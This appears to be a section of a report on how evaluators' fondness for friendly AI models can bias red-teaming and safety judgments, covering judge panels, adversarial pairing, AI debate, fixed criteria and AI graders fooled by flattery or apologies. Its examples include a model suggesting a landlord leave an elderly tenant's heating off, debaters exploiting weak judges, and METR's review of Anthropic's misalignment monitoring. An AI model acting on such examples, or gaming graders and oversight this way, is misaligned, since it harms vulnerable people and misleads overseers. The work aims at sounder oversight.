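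When the two versions of a conversation get different scores, the team should review both instead of simply averaging the scores. Charm may have hidden a fault if the neutral version scored higher, or been part of the fault if the original did. All this takes a lot of work, so a company might reserve it for a random sample of conversations and for any finding serious enough to delay a release.

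## Adversarial pairing, second judges and fixed criteria

A second judge can correct a tester's leniency only if the judge doesn't share it, and adding more judges who do share it doesn't help. Most people who work in AI use friendly chatbots every day, so a company could easily hire judges who are lenient for the same reasons as the tester.

### Why more judges don't remove a shared bias

Suppose a judge's harm score for a reply is the right score, plus a bias *b* that all the judges share, plus an individual error. The individual errors are independent, average out to zero and have a standard deviation of *s*. If a company averages the scores of *n* judges, the expected squared error is

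b² + s²/n

The individual errors partly cancel, so the second term shrinks as the company adds judges, but the first stays the same. If everyone scores harm 0.3 points too low and *s* is one point, the expected squared error falls from 1.09 with one judge to 0.13 with 25, and adding more judges can never bring it below 0.09.

Individual errors often aren't independent, since a joke that confuses one judge may confuse them all. If any two judges' errors have correlation ρ, the second term becomes s²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. *SLMJury* (2026) uses the same correction for panels of AI judges.

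| Number of judges | Expected squared error if individual errors are independent | Expected squared error if they correlate at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| 25 | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| Unlimited | 0.09 | 0.59 |

Voting can make a shared bias worse. Suppose a model is so likeable that each judge has a 60% chance of excusing a particular bad reply. If the judges decide independently, a panel of three will excuse it by majority vote 65% of the time, and a panel of 25 will excuse it 85% of the time.

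Finding judges with a different bias helps more. If 12 judges score harm 0.3 points too low and another 12 score it 0.3 points too high, the biases cancel and the expected squared error is about 0.04, compared with 0.13 for 24 lenient judges. A company can't count on biases cancelling this neatly, but if one group consistently scores higher than the other, it at least knows that something is wrong. It would get no such warning from 24 lenient judges, because they would agree with each other.

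### Second judges inside and outside the company

In their STAR project, Weidinger and colleagues usually had members of a group judge the conversations in which an attacker had tried to get hateful content about that group. These annotators said the model had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for annotators from outside the group. For stereotypes the gap was only three percentage points, which could easily be chance.

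STAR's annotators rated conversations on a four-point scale and wrote down their reasons. If the two ratings of a conversation were at least two points apart, a third person, the arbitrator, read the conversation and both sets of reasons, then gave a rating and an explanation. The researchers kept all three ratings. Arbitrators typically weighed both arguments and often identified the underlying disagreement, such as whether a story can count as promoting hate.

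Sending disagreements to an arbitrator can't detect leniency that both annotators share. If they both like the model and decide that it probably didn't break the rule, no arbitrator sees the conversation. A company could also send arbitrators a random sample of the cases on which annotators agreed, much as outside experts rechecked a random sample of auditors' visits in Gujarat.

Judges from outside organisations can have different loyalties. Anthropic released its 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk with two reviews, one internal and one by METR. Internal reviewers probably know the systems better, but outside reviewers have fewer colleagues at the company whom they might disappoint.

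A more recent case shows what a second reading can add. Anthropic judged in its August 2026 risk report that the risk of a misaligned model causing a catastrophe was low. METR's best guess, in its October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of their safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

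The two verdicts agreed, but anyone who compared only the verdicts would have missed a serious dispute about the reasons. The dispute matters because limited capability will stop being reassuring as models improve.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An equally independent reader with only the public report might therefore have judged the monitoring too generously. METR still wasn't confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. The review didn't address affection, so it can't show whether anyone at Anthropic judged Claude leniently out of fondness.

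For an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix explaining how they differed. This is good practice for any second judge because it lets readers check whether the criticism softened between versions.

### How adversarial pairing works

A second judge may still not look very hard for faults. *Adversarial pairing* assigns one person or system to find faults and another to defend what is being judged, before anyone reaches a verdict.

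Suppose a landlord tells a friendly model that an elderly tenant won't leave his flat. The model expresses sympathy about his mortgage and tells him he needs a court order to evict her. It adds that boiler repairs can take several weeks in winter. The tester scores the reply 1 out of 5 for harm because the model told him to go to court.

A company could use adversarial pairing on this conversation as follows:

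1. A judge who has never spoken to the model reads the conversation and privately records a score.
2. The company tosses a coin to decide which of two other people will accuse the model and which will defend it.
3. Each writes a short case that quotes the conversation. The accuser points out that nobody had asked about the boiler. The defender replies that the model stated the law correctly and that boilers do break.
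4. The accuser can put one more question to a saved copy of the conversation. Here the accuser asks, as the landlord, whether to leave the heating off until she goes. The model says that this might "help her consider her options".
5. The judge reads both cases and the new exchange, then records a second score with reasons.
6. The accuser and defender swap roles for the next conversation.

The fourth step matters most in this example because it produces evidence that the original tester never looked for. It also helps reduce the risk that testers will stop probing a warm model too soon, since an accuser who stops early has failed at the task.

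The company should keep both of the judge's scores. It could include some harmless conversations and some with planted faults to find out whether the accusers make the judge more accurate or just harsher.

### When people take their side too seriously

Assigning someone a side can create a new bias. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the case files of sexually violent offenders. The experts believed this was real consulting work. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, they attended a two-day workshop on the tests they would use, then returned weeks later to meet an actual lawyer. Some thought they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence, but everyone got the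 same four files.

Experts who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher risk scores. The differences ranged up to 0.85 standard deviations, at which the average prosecution expert scores an offender higher than about 80% of defence experts do. Psychologists call this *adversarial allegiance*. The researchers had assigned each expert to a side, whereas in real cases lawyers might hire experts who already lean their way.

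If experts shift their scores merely because of who they think is paying, then asking a tester who likes a model to make the case against it might well overcome the liking. But the shift could be larger than the bias it is meant to correct. At its largest, the effect of allegiance was bigger than the effect of expressing empathy in the experiment by Vera and colleagues, which was 0.52 standard deviations. A company therefore shouldn't use the accuser's score as its verdict, or assume that averaging it with the defender's will give the right answer.

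Murrie and colleagues compared only the two sides, so their results can't show which experts had moved further from an accurate score. Not every expert was biased, but the experts were poor judges of their own bias. When the researchers later sent them their scores for comparison, the experts still didn't see themselves as part of the problem, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* describes surveys in which forensic evaluators recommended willpower and introspection as remedies for bias, and saw more bias in their colleagues than in themselves.

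A newer experiment included a neutral group. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 psychologists and psychology students an ambiguous case of suspected child abuse. Each participant supposedly worked for the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. The three groups' ratings of the allegation's credibility didn't differ clearly (p = .060). But participants working for the defence were more likely than those working for the alleged victim's lawyer to pick evidence against the allegation as the most important (p = .047). Neither group differed clearly from the court group.

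Each side's letter emphasised its own view of the case, so the letters may have influenced people as well as loyalty did. Still, the result suggests that a company that checks only its overseers' final scores could miss partisanship in the evidence those overseers select. People working for the defence also found the case easier than those working for the court did. Someone who has been told which side to take may feel more certain than the evidence justifies.

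### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

Someone assigned to raise objections may also be less useful than someone who really has doubts. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which people discussed how much compensation someone should get. Each participant learned that two others also favoured a low amount. In some groups a third person argued for a high amount, either because he believed in it or because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. All the arguments were prewritten, and the sincere and assigned dissenters used the same ones.

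*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports that in earlier work, devil's advocates had mainly led people to think of more reasons for the view they already held. In their own experiment, Nemeth and her colleagues varied whether people knew the devil's advocate's real opinion and, if so, whether it matched the assigned one. They also measured the number and quality of the solutions people came up with. A sincere dissenter was better than all three kinds of devil's advocate.

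One reason may be that it is hard to have a real argument with someone who is pretending, as Charlan Nemeth suggests in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*. A judge who knows that the accuser was chosen by coin toss can dismiss a good point about the boiler as something the role required.

Assigned dissent may be useful. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. In some groups a devil's advocate criticised the plan, while the others compared opposing plans, a method called *dialectical inquiry*. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer. All the groups used some form of assigned dissent, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have done without it.

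A company could ask several people to score the reply privately and make whoever found it most harmful the accuser, instead of tossing a coin. The accuser would then be sincere. But the company might keep choosing the same harsh person, so it would still need a separate judge.

### People who judge debates between AI systems

The two sides can also be AI systems. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AIs argue for opposing answers while a person decides which is right. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie. If so, such debates could help people oversee models that know more than they do.

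Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) describe mixed early results from debate in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2022, short debates didn't help people answer difficult questions about a text. In 2024, Khan and colleagues let the debaters read a text that the judge couldn't see, and debate helped both people and weaker AI models judge the answers. Making the debaters more persuasive improved the results. But Kenton and colleagues found that without a hidden text, debate didn't consistently work better than asking the AI judge for an answer directly.

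Two newer experiments chose questions on which people were likely to start with mistaken beliefs. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged claims such as whether homemade cloth masks block particles less well than surgical masks. Carro and colleagues studied 507 people, using ten less familiar scientific topics, such as supersonic aircraft. Both teams compared debate with a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

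| Experiment | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | Accuracy before single adviser | Accuracy after single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate improved accuracy in both experiments, and a single adviser didn't. In the second experiment, the people who saw a debate happened to start below 50%, the score they would get by guessing, which makes their gain look larger than the gain in the first. Replacing all their answers with random guesses would have raised their accuracy by almost nine points. Their final score of 57.6% is also far too low for deciding whether to approve a dangerous model.

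The results for the single adviser may matter more for oversight. When people in the COVID-19 study began with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, only 49% still had the right answer at the end. Auditors are in much the same position when a model tries to talk them out of a correct finding, though they usually have more expertise and time than these participants had. A second AI that argues for the finding could help.

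Neither study varied the debaters' warmth, and it isn't clear that any debate experiment with human judges has. In both studies, the two debaters were copies of the same model, so both sides could use whatever charm it had, which is an advantage of debate. But if the question is whether the model's own reply was harmful, a judge who likes the model may want the defender to win, however charming the accuser is.

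Training could also undermine debate. Carro and colleagues cite a study in which debaters trained against a weaker AI judge learned to exploit that judge. Debaters trained to persuade people might learn to flatter them, for the same reason that models trained on raters' choices do.

Combining people's separate judgements also worked well in the newer experiment. When group members voted after reading a debate, with confident votes given more weight, the groups were right 65% of the time, up from 46% before the debate. In the groups that talked, discussion did not improve individual accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after.

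Discussion can remove useful disagreement. In one experiment, researchers required panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, to agree on an answer. When the panels deliberated after the debate, 54% of judges in the minority changed their answers, compared with 5% of those in the majority, and overall accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. If human panels behave similarly, two overseers who are fond of an AI could talk a third out of a correct finding, so a company should collect everyone's score before they meet.

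### Deciding in advance what counts

Liking can influence a score less when a rule determines most of it. In a *structured job interview*, every candidate gets the same questions in the same order, and the interviewer scores each answer against written descriptions of good and bad answers. Structured interviews generally predict job performance better than free-form conversations do.

But structure doesn't remove bias entirely, since small talk still affected scores in the interviews that Swider and colleagues studied. The timing of the criteria may matter too. In the appraisal experiments, liking made no clear difference to the ratings of people who had seen the rating form first. A red team could agree on what earns a 2 or a 4 before anyone talks to the model.

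Forensic research suggests that fixed criteria help more when they rely on facts than when they require an expert's judgment. Murrie and colleagues used two instruments, the PCL-R, which measures psychopathic traits, and the Static-99R, which estimates the risk of reoffending. Allegiance affected PCL-R scores more, according to Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training*. The PCL-R requires an expert to judge someone's personality, while the Static-99R relies on facts such as previous offences.

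Otzipka and Volbert tested a different structured method, the *analysis of competing hypotheses*, developed by a former intelligence analyst. Half their participants listed the evidence in a table and marked whether each item fitted or contradicted each of three explanations: the abuse happened, the child was lying, or someone had influenced the child's account. They then favoured the explanation with the least evidence against it. The method made no clear difference to their ratings or to which evidence they emphasised.

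The difference may be that participants still chose which evidence went into the table and how to mark it. If so, telling overseers to "consider both sides" will probably achieve little. A specific question, such as whether the model named a working method for tracking someone's phone, leaves them less choice.

Red-teaming often lacks fixed criteria. *What Counts as Attack Success?* reviewed 76 papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Most of the others borrowed a definition or left the decision to the software that scored the replies.

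The researchers then gave eight automated evaluators the same 1,040 replies from two older Llama models. The share of attacks rated successful ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the evaluator and the model. All eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the replies. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 replies that a human annotator had judged to be successful attacks.

One reply was an absurd fake news story about pirates who demanded a victim's underwear. Two evaluators flagged it for violence and two treated it as parody. They disagreed partly about what to measure, since a reply can do what an attacker asked without being able to hurt anyone.

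The success rate also depended on the cutoff. When an evaluator scored replies from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% if a 3 or higher counted as a success and 1.3% if only a 5 did. A team should choose its cutoff before seeing the results, because otherwise it could make a favourite model look more than three times as safe without changing any scores.

Among the evaluators, an AI model given written criteria and a yes-or-no question agreed best with the human labels. But those labels all came from one of the researchers, who found even a written rule hard to apply without the relevant knowledge. Someone who can't program may not know whether malicious code would work, and could give a likeable model the benefit of the doubt.

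Fixed criteria can also set how persistent testers must be. If every tester has to make ten attempts at each request, nobody can stop after two just because the model refused politely. But a checklist can't include harms nobody has thought of, so testers also need time to explore.

### AI graders as a substitute

A company could use AI graders to avoid bias from human affection, such as a rater's wish to protect a friendship with a model or sadness when the company retires it. But a model's friendly manner can still affect an AI grader's scores.

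In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite answers to make them more sycophantic while changing as little else as possible. For example, the model rewrote a plain answer about the benefits of exercise to call the question insightful and the user "absolutely right" to ask. Three AI graders, all now old, chose the sycophantic answers about 75% to 85% of the time. People chose them about 50% of the time, showing no overall preference for flattery.

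However, the people hadn't asked the questions themselves, so the praise wasn't meant for them. The researchers also tested preference models, which favoured sycophantic answers about as often as people did. The problem was therefore worst in general-purpose models used as graders.

An apology can also bias safety graders. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 older AI models on judging which of two replies was safer. In one test, both replies contained the same harmful content, but one began with an apology and a refusal. For instance, a model might say it couldn't respond to a request for ten tweets about a conspiracy theory, then write all ten. The right verdict was a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo almost always called the apologetic version safer.

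The effect was much smaller when the graders compared replies from two different models. Adding apologies to one model's replies changed its win rate by up to 15 percentage points, and one grader, Command R, marked apologies down. The researchers also tried a friendly closing line offering further help, which is closer to warmth as this report defines it. In the comparisons between models, it changed the results by at most two points. So these graders seem to have responded to words that usually accompany a refusal rather than to friendliness in general.

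Panels of different AI graders were more robust, but apologies and other superficial features still affected even the best panels. Graders tend to make the same mistakes. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) found that a panel of 32 AI judges was worth only about two independent votes when they measured right and wrong answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had earlier found about the same for nine judges.

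Adding judges helps less when their errors are correlated. If ρ is the correlation between judges' errors, *n* judges are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. If 32 judges are worth two, ρ is about 0.48, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 1/0.48, or about 2.1. The figure depends on the task and on what researchers measure. When Li and colleagues compared the panel's answers with the full range of human opinion, the same 32 judges were worth between 2.3 and 3.8 people.

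Using models from different companies doesn't fully prevent shared errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that mixed panels still did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. In *SLMJury*, the best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. Model graders also tend to rate their own answers too highly, even when authorship is hidden.

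AI graders are therefore a poor replacement for people, but they could be useful as second judges because their biases probably differ from those of a tester who likes the model. A company could have a person and a grader score each conversation separately, and send large disagreements to an arbitrator. The company should first test the grader by adding apologies and compliments to a hundred replies already known to be harmful, and counting how many verdicts change.
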